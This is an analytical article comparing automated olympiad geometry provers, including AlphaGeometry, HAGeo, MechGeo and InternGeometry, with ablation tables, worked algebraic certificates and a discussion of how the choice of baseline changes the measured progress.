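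AlphaGeometry's network receives the problem statement and writes one construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram. Its first suggestion is often useless, so the program uses beam search, which keeps many partial attempts at once. The network suggests 32 additions for each figure the program has kept, and the engine tests the enlarged figures. If none yields a proof, the program keeps the 512 that the network ranks highest and repeats the process, for up to 16 rounds. With a full beam, it can test 512 × 32 = 16,384 figures in one round. The team ran these tests on 10,000 processors shared among the 30 problems.

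### Weakening AlphaGeometry one part at a time

Trinh and colleagues also ran AlphaGeometry with one part removed or reduced, a test that researchers call an ablation.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| No fine-tuning | 23 |
| No pretraining | 21 |
| 20% of the training data | 21 |
| Beam of 8 instead of 512 | 21 |
| Two rounds instead of 16 | 21 |

The result without pretraining is surprising at first, because most pretraining examples contain no auxiliary points. Trinh and colleagues suggest that these examples teach the network what the engine can prove by itself, and therefore what kind of auxiliary point would help it. The useful points may differ from one engine to another.

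A two-round search can add at most two points. The engine solves 14 problems without help, so seven of the 11 additional problems solved with the network needed at most two points. Some of the others needed longer constructions. The proof of Problem 3 from 2015, one of the three hardest solved problems judged by contestants' marks, has three auxiliary points.

Every weakened version solved more problems than the 18 solved with the written rules, even the version with less than 2% of the original beam size. The network was clearly better than those rules at picking points for this engine. But none of the ablations replaced the network with random choice. If the engine had also solved 21 problems with random points, the network would have accounted for only the last four.

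### HAGeo: coincidences in the drawing

HAGeo, the program that solved 28 problems without a neural network, needs no graphics processor. Researchers at Microsoft, ETH Zurich and the University of California, Los Angeles described it in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, which they released in December 2025 and presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

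Like AlphaGeometry, HAGeo first runs a DD+AR engine on the original figure. If that fails, it looks for coincidences in the numerical drawing. Two lines usually meet somewhere, but a third line through the same point suggests an underlying theorem.

The triangle with A at (1, 3), B at (0, 0) and C at (4, 0) provides an example. Its altitudes meet at H = (1, 1), and the midpoint of AH is W = (1, 2). The midpoints of the three sides are (2, 0), (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and the circle through them has its centre at (1.5, 1) and a squared radius of 1.25. The squared distance from W to this centre is

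(1 − 1.5)² + (2 − 1)² = 1.25.

So W lies on the circle, although its definition doesn't involve the circle. HAGeo would therefore add W to its candidates.

The program looks for several kinds of coincidence:

- three or more lines, or a mixture of lines and circles, that pass through one point
- a midpoint that lies on another line or circle
- the reflection of one point in another that lies on another line or circle
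- the foot of a perpendicular that lies on a second line
- an existing point that lies on several lines and circles, which the program may construct again under a new name

HAGeo also includes some random constructions, in case the useful point has no visible coincidence. It picks one of all these candidates at random and repeats the process for six rounds. The engine then runs on the enlarged figure. If it finds no proof, HAGeo discards the added points and starts again with a new selection, up to 4,096 times on IMO-AG-30.

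Using the drawing this way doesn't assume what the program has to prove. In the example, the engine receives only the fact that W is the midpoint of AH, and it still has to derive that W lies on the circle. AlphaGeometry's engine already uses a drawing for other checks, so HAGeo needs no extra information about the problem.

HAGeo's engine solves 15 of the 30 problems by itself and 28 with these added points. An IMO gold medallist checked the proofs. In the comparison with Wu's method, six problems were solved only with AlphaGeometry's network. HAGeo must have solved at least four of those six, since it missed only two problems in total.

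The team also tested a simpler version that adds random constructions without looking for coincidences. It solved 25 problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry. The program applies constructions from a standard menu, such as a midpoint or an intersection, to randomly chosen parts of the figure, so it still benefits from what people know about useful constructions. Adding six points at once also lets a single attempt cover 15 different pairs of points, and the attempt can succeed if any one of those pairs is enough for a proof.

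### The 409 harder problems

The HAGeo team ran the same comparison on its 409 rated problems. Each version of HAGeo had 2,048 attempts per problem, a number the team chose to roughly match the number of engine runs in AlphaGeometry's search.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 273 | 162 | 189 | 228 |
| 4 and above | 136 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
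| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

Random points beat AlphaGeometry on the easier problems and tie with it on the harder ones. HAGeo's search for coincidences helps at both levels. HAGeo and its random version use the same engine and the same number of attempts, so the difference of 59 problems must come from choosing better points. More attempts don't close the gap. Random points solved 218 problems with 8,192 attempts, while HAGeo solved 263 with 2,048 attempts and 287 with 8,192.

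### Better points or a better engine?

These results show that a program without a neural network can now beat AlphaGeometry. But the programs also have different engines and search settings, so the results don't show that AlphaGeometry's network chose points no better than chance.

One difference is that HAGeo's engine is about 24 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. In the comparison, the team stopped every engine run after 60 seconds. AlphaGeometry's engine averages 42.8 seconds on the IMO problems before the network adds any points, so it probably exceeded the limit on many of the figures with added points. The program would then have missed any proof the new point made possible. A fast engine also makes it practical to add six points at a time.

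HAGeo's engine, like AlphaGeometry2's, accepts two names for the same point, which allows arguments that AlphaGeometry could not make, whatever auxiliary points it was given. HAGeo's language describes lines and circles directly, whereas AlphaGeometry's describes only points. The HAGeo team tried to keep the two translations of the 409 problems as similar as possible, for example by adding a circle's centre to the HAGeo version wherever the AlphaGeometry version needed it.

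To fit AlphaGeometry onto a 64-core machine, the team also reduced its search, using a beam of 16, 64 suggestions per figure and eight rounds. That allows at most 16 × 64 × 8 = 8,192 engine runs, compared with 512 × 32 × 16 = 262,144 in the original settings. But the team gave AlphaGeometry extra time, with 90 minutes for the network and another 90 for the engine. AlphaGeometry's score on IMO-AG-30 appears to come from its published proofs, so the smaller search affects only the comparison on the 409 problems.

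In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 112 for AlphaGeometry on those problems, much lower than the HAGeo team's 177. They excluded five problems that AlphaGeometry's language could not express, far too few to explain the difference. They used a wider beam but allowed only an hour per problem, so the slow engine may have run out of time. AlphaGeometry's score on this set therefore depends heavily on who runs it and how.

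### The missing experiment

Testing each method of choosing auxiliary points with each engine would separate the effect of the engine from the effect of the points. The published scores on IMO-AG-30 cover only some of these combinations.

| Source of added points | AlphaGeometry's engine | HAGeo's engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 15 |
| Random constructions | No published run | 25 |
| Chou's written rules | 18 | No published run |
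| HAGeo's coincidences | No published run | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry's network | 25 | No published run |

The most informative missing test would be to run random constructions on AlphaGeometry's own engine. If they solved about 25 problems with the computing power that AlphaGeometry had in 2024, the network would have added almost nothing. If they solved near 18, the network would have been valuable, and HAGeo's random version would owe its success to a better engine. Running AlphaGeometry's network on HAGeo's engine would instead show how much the old engine had limited the network.

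A fair experiment would use identical translations, give every method the same number of engine runs, and let each run finish. It would report scores after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs, because with enough attempts even random choice will find most short constructions. It should also retest the network after retraining it on proofs from HAGeo's engine. AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems without pretraining, which suggests that a network has to learn how its particular engine behaves.

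Zhu and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They built a new engine, about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, and tested it both with their own version of HAGeo's rules and with a neural network of two billion parameters. One version of the network received only the formal text as input, while the other also received a picture of the figure. They used the two familiar test sets and 95 formal IMO problems from the Newclid project.

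| Source of added points | IMO-AG-30 | 95 IMO problems | 409 rated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 103 |
| HAGeo-style rules, 8,192 attempts | 26 | 59 | 270 |
| Network, text only | 28 | 59 | 270 |
| Network, text and picture | 29 | 63 | 278 |

With the same engine, the text-only network solved two more problems than the rules on the smallest set and the same number on the other two. Adding the picture helped a little. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the search budgets are not equal, and the network's beam of 512 with 32 suggestions per figure allowed it more than 8,192 engine runs. Its small lead may therefore partly reflect a longer search. This network is different from AlphaGeometry's and 13 times larger, so the result doesn't establish what the original network contributed in 2024. But it suggests that good written rules and a fast engine leave little for a network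 to improve on these problems.

The choice of engine mattered about as much as the choice between rules and network. Zhu and colleagues ran the same rules on two other engines, solving 25 IMO-AG-30 problems with AlphaGeometry2's engine and 23 with the latest version of Newclid. They report that they could not test HAGeo's engine because its code was not public.

### An invalid step in a published proof

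The HAGeo team found a mistake in step 9 of AlphaGeometry's proof of Problem 1 from 2020, according to an appendix to *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. The step takes as known that the angle between lines PO and AM equals the angle between ON and NM, and that the angle between DO and AZ equals the angle between ON and NE. It then concludes that the angle between PO and AM equals the angle between DO and AZ.

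This follows only if NM and NE are the same line, but the written proof never establishes that M, N and E are collinear. Because of this gap, the HAGeo team credits AlphaGeometry with only 24 problems. They suggested that a programming error could be responsible for the gap.

The fault could lie in the engine's reasoning or only in how it wrote out the proof. Trinh and colleagues explain that their engine stores some facts, such as which points share a line, in the structure of its data, and spells out the steps that use them only when it prints the finished proof. The engine might have proved that M, N and E lie on a line and then left this out of the text, or it might equally have taken the fact from the drawing without proving it. *Newclid* reports that AlphaGeometry's engine uses rules in its code that are missing from its published list, which is another reason for caution. Rerunning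 the problem and tracing where the engine got the missing fact would settle the matter, but nobody has published such a check.

As far as is known, the AlphaGeometry team has not publicly answered the criticism. *Author Correction* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) amended the Nature paper, but it appeared in March 2024, 21 months before the HAGeo paper. Later papers have generally kept the original score. Zhu and colleagues still mark the 2020 problem as solved by AlphaGeometry, so its total in their paper remains 25.

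An error in one problem makes little difference to the comparison with Wu's method or HAGeo. It raises more doubt about counting every reported proof as a solution, because it went unnoticed for almost two years in one of the most widely discussed AI papers of 2024.

### Neural provers after AlphaGeometry

TongGeometry uses two language models. One suggests where to search next, and the other, a value model, estimates how many steps remain before a proof. Zhang and colleagues trained them on problems that TongGeometry had generated, 6.7 billion of which needed auxiliary points. The complete system solved all 30 IMO problems, each within 38 minutes, on a machine with 32 processor cores and one consumer graphics card. Without the value model, it solved 28 and missed 2000 P6 and 2008 P6, the two hardest in the set.

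The contribution of the networks is easier to see on TongGeometry's 225 other olympiad problems. Adding auxiliary points raised TongGeometry's score from 101 to 183, while AlphaGeometry's network raised its score from 74 to 102. TongGeometry had an advantage here because its developers had used statistics from the same pool of olympiad problems to guide how they generated training data, although the test problems did not appear in that data. Still, AlphaGeometry's network added far less on this set than its results on the IMO problems would suggest.

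AlphaGeometry2 also gets most of its score from added points. Its engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50. A single search with one network raises this to 38, and several parallel searches reach 42. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, these searches use different networks and strategies, some adding one point at a time and others adding several. When an attempt fails, the program saves any new facts it has proved about the original figure, and the other searches can use them. This is valid because those facts remain true without the extra points used to prove them.

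Before it suggests a point, AlphaGeometry2's network also receives three lists of facts: those the engine has already proved, those it could prove if it assumed the conclusion, and those that merely hold in the drawing. The third list contains the kind of information that HAGeo's rules look for. The network has to learn which of these facts are useful, while HAGeo chooses among them at random.

Two tests show how much AlphaGeometry2 still depends on trying many points. On 26 problems that need auxiliary points, its networks solved two when limited to their single most likely answer and nine when allowed 32 varied answers, both without a search tree. In the other test, the program could already solve 27 of the 50 problems after one network had trained for only 250 steps, on about 200 million symbols. The engine alone solves 16, and this kind of network eventually adds 22 more, so half of that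 gain came from very brief training. After so little training, the network may have learned little more than how to write a valid construction, which would fit HAGeo's finding that random constructions already solve many problems.

Zhu and colleagues' test of AlphaGeometry2's engine allows another comparison. On IMO-AG-30, the engine solves 15 problems alone, 25 with HAGeo-style rules, 28 with one network search and 30 with the full system. The networks' lead over written rules is three to five problems, compared with seven in the original AlphaGeometry paper. The networks had become much larger by then, with up to 3.3 billion parameters, but the rules had also improved. The rule-based and network scores in this newer comparison come from different teams with very different computing power, so a longer search may explain part of the lead.

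A network's extra search does not always produce a simpler proof. Zhu and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points to solve Problem 6 from 2008, and they present a new solution that adds only two. The HAGeo paper had already given a proof with two added points, both feet of perpendiculars, which its program found without any training.

To test a small training set, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid-Omni*, generated 100,000 problems that need auxiliary points, a thousandth of AlphaGeometry's total. They used them to fine-tune an existing mathematical language model with seven billion parameters. The model solved 22 of the 30 IMO problems when combined with a new engine that solves 16 alone. AlphaGeometry had solved 21 when trained on 20 million of its examples. However, the newer model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, while AlphaGeometry's network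 was trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show that 100,000 examples can replace 20 million in general.

General language models without this special training did poorly at the same task. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to suggest points, first for AlphaGeometry's engine and then for HAGeo's. Every combination solved 17 problems, against 25 for HAGeo's random constructions. This gap is little evidence of what a general model could do today, because both models are well behind the current ones and HAGeo's engine is faster than AlphaGeometry's. But a score of 15 or 17 with a language model's suggestions was a weak baseline for AlphaGeometry's network, since a program that picks standard constructions at random can do much better with a good engine.

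## Language models that pass algebra to a checked solver

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash added little when researchers asked them to suggest auxiliary points. General language models took on much more of the work in MechGeo, which Shen and colleagues released in August 2026. In this system, a general model plans the whole proof and passes the heavy calculation to a computer algebra system, a program that manipulates polynomials exactly. Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof, then checks the result. Sinha and colleagues had run Wu's method and AlphaGeometry independently of each other, whereas MechGeo uses classical algebra for parts of a single proof.

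### From an English problem to a checked proof

MechGeo first uses a language model to translate the English problem into a small geometric language, which fixed rules then convert into a Lean statement. If Lean rejects the statement, or a second language model flags it as not matching the original problem, the first model is given the feedback and tries again, up to four times.

The proving half of the program receives only the Lean statement. A language model writes an informal plan that lists auxiliary points and intermediate facts (lemmas). It proves some lemmas with theorems already in Lean's mathematical library. For others, it selects the relevant hypotheses and translates them into polynomials in the points' coordinates. Each translation rule is a Lean-checked theorem that produces an equivalent statement, so this step cannot replace the problem with an easier one. If the original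 statement is false, the model can submit a counterexample, which Lean also checks.

Lean works with real coordinates, so MechGeo can also handle conditions about order, such as one point lying between two others. It proves these with case analysis and lemmas about signs, and uses the algebra system mainly for equations.

### Certificates

Lean doesn't have to trust the algebra system, because the system returns a certificate that Lean can check by multiplying out. Suppose the hypotheses are p1 = 0, …, pn = 0 and the conclusion is q = 0. The certificate is a list of polynomials c1, …, cn for which

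q = c1p1 + … + cnpn.

The identity that proved the square theorem is a certificate. With p1 = x5, p2 = x4 − x2, p3 = x3 − x1 and p4 = x2² − x1², it reads

q = x3·p1 + x2·p2 − x1·p3 + p4.

Finding the multipliers x3, x2, −x1 and 1 took four divisions, while checking them takes one expansion. In a large problem, the search may produce enormous intermediate polynomials, but Lean never has to process them. If a bug in the algebra system produced a wrong multiplier, the two sides would differ and Lean would reject the proof.

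Grégoire, Pottier and Théry had already applied certificates of this kind to geometry in 2011, and Shen and colleagues took 22 of their test problems from that work. In MechGeo, a language model decides which parts of a proof to send to the algebra system.

### Splitting Problem 1 from 2008

Problem 1 from the 2008 IMO shows how this helps. H is the point where the altitudes of triangle ABC meet. For each side, the circle centred at its midpoint and passing through H cuts the side at two points. The contestant must prove that these six points lie on one circle.

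A direct translation needs coordinates for 11 points: the three corners, H, the six intersections, and O, the centre of the circle through the corners. That gives 22 variables and 16 quadratic equations.

MechGeo's plan is to show that all six intersections are equally far from O. Let M be the midpoint of BC and A1 one of the two intersections on BC. O is equally far from B and C, so OM is perpendicular to BC, and Pythagoras's theorem gives OA1² = OM² + MA1². The circle around M passes through both A1 and H, so MA1 = MH and therefore

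OA1² = OM² + MH².

This lemma involves only A1, B, C, H and O, which have ten coordinates in total. It needs three quadratic equations and the condition that B and C are distinct. The other five intersections have lemmas of the same form. Two more small calculations show that OM² + MH² is the same for all three sides, so eight small systems replace the large one.

The lemma is simple enough to certify by hand in well-chosen coordinates. M is the origin and BC lies on the horizontal axis, so B = (−u, 0) and C = (u, 0). The other points are A1 = (a, b), O = (s, t) and H = (m, n). The hypotheses, with constant factors dropped, are as follows.

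| Hypothesis | Polynomial that equals zero |
|---|---|
| OB = OC | p1 = us |
| A1 lies on BC | p2 = ub |
| MA1 = MH | p3 = a² + b² − m² − n² |

The conclusion becomes q = a² + b² − 2as − 2bt − m² − n², and multiplying out confirms that

u·q = u·p3 − 2a·p1 − 2t·p2.

The lemma therefore holds under the non-degeneracy condition u ≠ 0, which means that B and C are different points.

Classical algebra can also solve this problem without splitting it, although Sun and colleagues' polynomials grew to 16,172 terms. JGEX quickly proved the second half with Wu's method, but users have to trust its arithmetic. MechGeo proved the whole theorem, and Lean checked the proof. Splitting should help most when the full calculation runs out of memory, but Shen and colleagues have not published a comparison of MechGeo with and without it.

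### Results on olympiad problems

For their main test, Shen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to translate 43 past IMO problems and GPT-5.6 Sol to prove them. They also tried the geometry problem from the 2026 IMO and the 14 geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, a collection already written in Lean.

| Outcome | 43 past IMO problems | IMO 2026 P2 | Lean-IMO-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved as first stated | 29 | 1 | 12 |
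| Refuted by a counterexample | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Proved after experts repaired the statement | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 29 direct proofs, 28 took less than two hours each and the other took two hours and six minutes. On Lean-IMO-Bench, the best earlier system had proved two of the 14 statements.

MechGeo solved all 43 past problems in the collection, but it may not be able to solve every IMO geometry problem. The IMO set 45 geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 alone, so the collection leaves some out. The language models may also have seen published solutions to the old problems during training.

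The 2026 problem is a better test because GPT-5.6 Sol finished training before the contest, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). K and L are points inside triangle ABC, and three pairs of angles are equal. The task is to prove that the midpoints of AB and AC are equally far from the centre of the circle through A, K and L. MechGeo translated the problem without human repairs and produced a 569-line proof in 82 minutes.

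The Lean statement uses undirected angles, so two equal angles might turn the same way or opposite ways. The proof therefore starts by using the conditions that place the points K and L inside particular triangles to work out which side of certain lines they lie on. It concludes that the angles in each pair turn the same way. Wu's method could not have done this part because it cannot express the condition that a point lies inside a triangle.

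### How much the algebra contributes

Shen and colleagues also weakened MechGeo in two steps. They used a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and gave it two hours for each of 231 geometry statements, most from outside the IMO.

| Version | Statements proved |
|---|---|
| Full MechGeo | 73 |
| No computer algebra system | 29 |
| No computer algebra system or tools for translating into polynomials | 19 |

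MechGeo needed the algebra system to beat Numina-Lean-Agent, a general Lean prover that solved 44 of the same statements with the same language model. Without the algebra system, MechGeo lost 60% of its proofs and fell behind.

Changing the language model had an even larger effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the full program proved 175 of the 231 statements. Shen and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with this stronger model, which might need less help because it can do more of the algebra itself.

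They also did not test the classical baseline for MechGeo, which would translate each whole statement into polynomials and run a Gröbner basis calculation in the algebra system, without a language model. Wu's method solved half of IMO-AG-30 without a plan, so classical algebra might solve a good share of these statements too. Until somebody runs that test, it is unclear how much the language model adds to algebra alone, because the ablation measures only the algebra's contribution.

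### Fourteen false theorems

Most of the 14 false IMO statements left out a condition that readers take from the picture. MechGeo's counterexample to Problem 2 from 2007 flattens the "parallelogram" ABCD onto a line, with D at (0, 0), A at (0.2, 0), F and G at (0.5, 0), B and C at (1, 0), and E at (0.75, 1). Angles DAF and FAB should be equal under the theorem, but here they are 180 degrees and zero.

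Other missing conditions are easier to overlook. One statement in Lean-IMO-Bench defined a point as the second intersection of two circles but did not require the circles to be different. If the circles coincide, every point on them qualifies. Another statement allowed two points of tangency to lie on the extensions of a triangle's sides instead of on the sides.

Experts often missed such errors. Three of them reviewed 200 translations, including the 43 from the IMO, and judged by majority vote that 157 were faithful. MechGeo then found counterexamples to 22 of the 157. A proof doesn't guarantee a correct translation either, since MechGeo also proved 17 of the other 43, which the experts had rejected.

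These errors matter for older scores too. A sound prover cannot prove a false statement, so if a translation error makes a benchmark problem false, the error is scored as the prover's failure. Novotný's prover succeeded only after he added missing conditions by hand. Some failures of Wu's method and Gröbner bases on IMO-AG-30 may have a similar cause, but nobody has checked. AlphaGeometry's engine avoids many of these cases by checking conditions in a drawing of the intended figure.

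### A language model with a rule-based engine

InternGeometry pairs a general language model with a rule-based engine instead of an algebra system. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the engine on Newclid, adding theorems and letting one point have two names. They presented the work, *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, at ICLR 2026.

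At each step, the model reasons in ordinary language and then either adds a point or proposes an intermediate fact for the engine to prove. The engine reports whether this worked, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. An attempt can last 200 steps, so the program keeps a short record of what it has tried and proved.

InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50, compared with 42 for AlphaGeometry2 and an average of 40.9 for gold medallists. It also solved the geometry problem from the 2025 IMO. When the model could only add points, and not propose intermediate facts, its score fell to 35. AlphaGeometry's network has the same restriction.

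The 44 problems InternGeometry solved include two that AlphaGeometry2 had missed, 2018 P6 and 2023 P6. AlphaGeometry2's developers had suggested that the problems it missed might need advanced techniques such as inversion, which their engine lacks. InternGeometry solved the 2018 problem with added points, angle chasing and basic theorems. Most of the six problems it failed to solve involve inequalities or an arbitrary number of points, which its engine cannot express.

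InternGeometry's extra training used about 13,000 examples and 1.91 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), far less than the roughly 300 million theorems and up to a trillion tokens used for AlphaGeometry2. But InternGeometry started from a 32-billion-parameter model that had already learned a great deal of mathematics, and these figures leave out that model's training. Solving problems also took a lot of computation. InternGeometry could make up to 256 attempts per problem, and an average attempt produced about 90,000 tokens, so all 256 would produce about 23 million.

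### Geometry in plain language

General language models can now also write complete geometry proofs in English without an engine or an algebra system. A table in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* suggests otherwise, listing scores of zero for OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini "thinking" model on both IMO-AG-30 and IMO-AG-50.

Those zeros were out of date when the journal published them in October 2025. Three months earlier, Gemini Deep Think had solved five problems at the IMO, including geometry, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's experimental model also solved five, and that the IMO certified Gemini's result while former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs.

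In 2026, several general models solved the same geometry problem that MechGeo proved in Lean. Official IMO graders gave full marks to a solution from a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which used no outside tools and scored 30 points overall, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest in tests described in the *AutoFyn Technical Report*, where a second AI model audited each proof and three former medallists reviewed the audits. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, also scored a perfect 42.

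Proofs in English still need a reliable grader. Nemotron's system used language models to grade its own work, and they estimated its score at about 32 points when the actual score was 30. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, the whole error came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave each solution one point. A separate panel of language models also scored these two solutions too high, so using more models did not expose the gaps. Lean would have rejected formal versions of those solutions, because it does not accept a proof with a missing step.

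## How the choice of baseline changes the measured speed

Several programs now solve IMO geometry problems at gold-medal level. Machines have therefore improved from the level of the average contestant, who scores 15.2 on IMO-AG-30, to that of the average gold medallist, who scores 25.9. The measured speed of this improvement depends on the starting point. Depending on the choice, AlphaGeometry accounts for nearly all of the improvement, about a third of it, or none, and the whole improvement took between three months and 47 years.

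### Four baselines and their uses

| Baseline | Question it can settle | Score on IMO-AG-30 |
|---|---|---|
| Best published score at the time | How far did the new result move the record? | 10 |
| Old algorithms, run well today | What could existing software already do? | 15 |
| Best system without a neural network that anyone can build today | Does the task need a neural network? | 18, then 21, then 28 |
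| The same system with its network removed | What did the network add to this program? | 14, or 18 with written rules in its place |

The published record is less reliable than it appears, because nobody had reported a score on these 30 problems before the AlphaGeometry team assembled them. The "previous" score of ten first appeared in the same paper as the score of 25. The closest earlier result was Novotný's 11 out of 17, on a set that only partly overlaps with this one.

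The best system without a neural network keeps improving. AlphaGeometry led it by seven problems in January 2024 and by four in April 2024, and trailed it by three in December 2025. Comparing against the newest such system helps decide whether olympiad geometry needs a neural network. HAGeo solved 28 of these problems without one, so most of them don't. But HAGeo's score doesn't measure how good geometry provers were in 2023, because its engine did not exist then.

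Removing the network from the program shows that it added 11 solved problems, seven more than Chou's written rules added. This comparison does not show the state of the field before the program, because the engine was as new as the network.

### How much of the range one step covered

The range from average contestant to gold medallist is 25.9 − 15.2 = 10.7 problems wide. AlphaGeometry's share of it is

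(25 − the larger of the baseline and 15.2) / 10.7.

The formula ignores any progress below 15.2, because that happens before a program enters the range.

| Baseline | Score | All parts available since | Share covered by AlphaGeometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, first run | 10 | 2008 | 92% |
| Wu's method, second run | 15 | 2008 | 92% |
| DD+AR | 14 | January 2024 | 92% |
| DD+AR with written rules | 18 | January 2024 | 65% |
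| Wu's method and DD+AR | 21 | January 2024 | 37% |
| Random points with HAGeo's engine | 25 | December 2025 | 0% |

The 2008 date is that of JGEX. Wu's method itself is 30 years older.

Correcting the score for Wu's method from ten to 15 cuts AlphaGeometry's lead by a third, from 15 problems to ten, but the share of the human range that AlphaGeometry covers stays at 92% because both scores are below the average contestant's. The correction does change how the years before 2024 look, since it puts old software within a fifth of a problem of the average contestant. The baselines in the table that reduce that share all depend either on algebraic reasoning, which the AlphaGeometry team added to the deductive database in January 2024, or on HAGeo's later engine.

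The table leaves out a combination of older methods that could make the jump smaller. JGEX contains a deductive database as well as Wu's method, so a user in 2008 could have tried both on every problem. The published totals imply that the pair would solve between 15 and 21 problems. Wu's method alone solves 15. The deductive database of 2000 solves seven, which should all be among the 14 that DD+AR solves, and Wu's method misses six of those 14, so the database could add at most six.

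Most of that interval is unlikely. If the database's seven problems were a random selection from the 14, about three would be new, for a total of 18, and only eight of the 3,432 possible selections would include none of the six problems that Wu's method misses. The selection isn't really random, since the database solves the problems that need the least arithmetic with angles. Still, it would be surprising if the pair solved fewer than 16 problems, and 16 is enough to pass the average contestant. If the pair solves 18, AlphaGeometry's share falls to 65%, and no part of the pair is newer than 2008. Chou's written rules for auxiliary points are also old, and they raise the deductive database's score from seven to nine. Including them raises the maximum possible total to 23. A reasonable guess is 19, which would reduce AlphaGeometry's share to 56%.

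The shares also depend on where the range begins. A range starting at the average bronze medallist's 19.3 is only 6.6 problems wide. AlphaGeometry covers 86% of it from any baseline up to 19, and 61% from the combined baseline of 21. Counting AlphaGeometry's disputed proof as a failure has a smaller effect, lowering the 92% to 82% and the 37% to 28%.

Using the full set of 50 problems changes the measured speed more. AlphaGeometry only reaches the bronze medallists' average on that set, so the whole improvement from bronze to gold came with AlphaGeometry2. Its larger networks explain only part of that improvement, because AlphaGeometry2 could also express many more of the problems.

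### How long the crossing took

Three results could mark the date when machines passed the average gold medallist. In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues reported that Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27 of 30 problems. In December 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that TongGeometry solved all 30. In February 2025, AlphaGeometry2 became the first to pass the gold average on the full set of 50.

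The start of the crossing is much harder to date.

| When machines reached the average contestant's level | Time until April 2024 | Time until February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, the first published score above 15.2 | 3 months | 13 months |
| September 2008, when JGEX offered Wu's method and a deductive database | 15 years 7 months | 16 years 5 months |
| 2000, when the deductive database appeared in print | 24 years | 25 years |
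| 1978, when Wu published his method | 46 years | 47 years |

The choice of starting date changes the measured time by more than four decades, compared with ten months for the choice of gold date. Strictly, Wu's method alone never enters the range, because it solves 15 problems and the range starts at 15.2. The rows for 2000 and 2008 are valid only if the deductive database solves at least one problem that Wu's method misses. The row for 1978 is valid only if 15 counts as close enough and the computers of the time could have done the calculations.

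Systems without a neural network took 23 months to go from passing the average contestant to passing the gold medallists. DD+AR with written rules did the first in January 2024, and HAGeo did the second in December 2025. AlphaGeometry, with its network, came close to gold almost two years before a program without one reached that level. That head start is a better argument for the network than its lead over Wu's method, because it compares when different approaches reached similar levels.

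### Could an older computer have solved the problems?

Nobody appears to have repeated the laptop run of Wu's method on old hardware, but a chess experiment gives a rough idea of how much slower it would be. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* lists how many positions per second the chess program Stockfish 8 could examine on home computers of different ages. The last two columns below scale up the laptop's times, which were under five seconds for 14 of the proofs and three minutes for the fifteenth.

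| Computer | Thousand positions per second | Five-second proof | Three-minute proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 5950X (2021) | 71,485 | 5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) | 127 | 47 minutes | 28 hours |
| Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) | 6.2 | 16 hours | 24 days |
| 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) | 1 | 4 days | 149 days |

These times are probably too long. The 2021 processor has 16 cores, and a chess program can use them all at once, whereas Wu's method runs as one sequence of steps. Dividing by 16 reduces the times on the 1989 machine to about six hours and nine days. Other differences, such as memory speed, could change these estimates by a factor of a few in either direction.

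Even on the pessimistic figures, a home computer from 1999 could have finished all 15 proofs within the 48 hours per problem that Trinh and colleagues allowed. If the adjustment for cores is right, the 1989 machine could have finished 14 of them; otherwise, it could not have finished any of the slower ones.

Memory could have been a bigger obstacle than speed. The laptop had 16 gigabytes, and it ran out of memory on all 11 problems that Wu's method tried and failed to solve. Sinha and colleagues do not report how much memory the successful proofs used. The largest polynomial in the worked proof of Problem 1 from 2008 had 16,172 terms in about 22 variables. With one byte for each exponent and eight for the coefficient, each term takes 30 bytes and the whole polynomial about half a megabyte, which a good computer of the late 1980s could hold. Dongming Wang's proof from that period included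 a 10,980-term polynomial, so provers could already handle calculations of nearly this size. But other problems in the set may need far larger polynomials, and JGEX could not have run on those machines because it is written in Java, a language from the 1990s.

It is therefore reasonable to date the score of 15 to JGEX's release in 2008, and probably to the late 1990s if somebody had written an efficient program. Dating it to the 1980s is more optimistic, and 1978 isn't credible.

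The 30 problems come from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022, so nobody could have attempted most of them in 1999. Anyone who gives an early date therefore has to assume that an old computer would have done about as well on the problems of its own time, compared with the contestants of that time. Novotný's result partly supports this, since his 17 problems go back to 1984, but he ran them in 2004 and there are no matching human averages.

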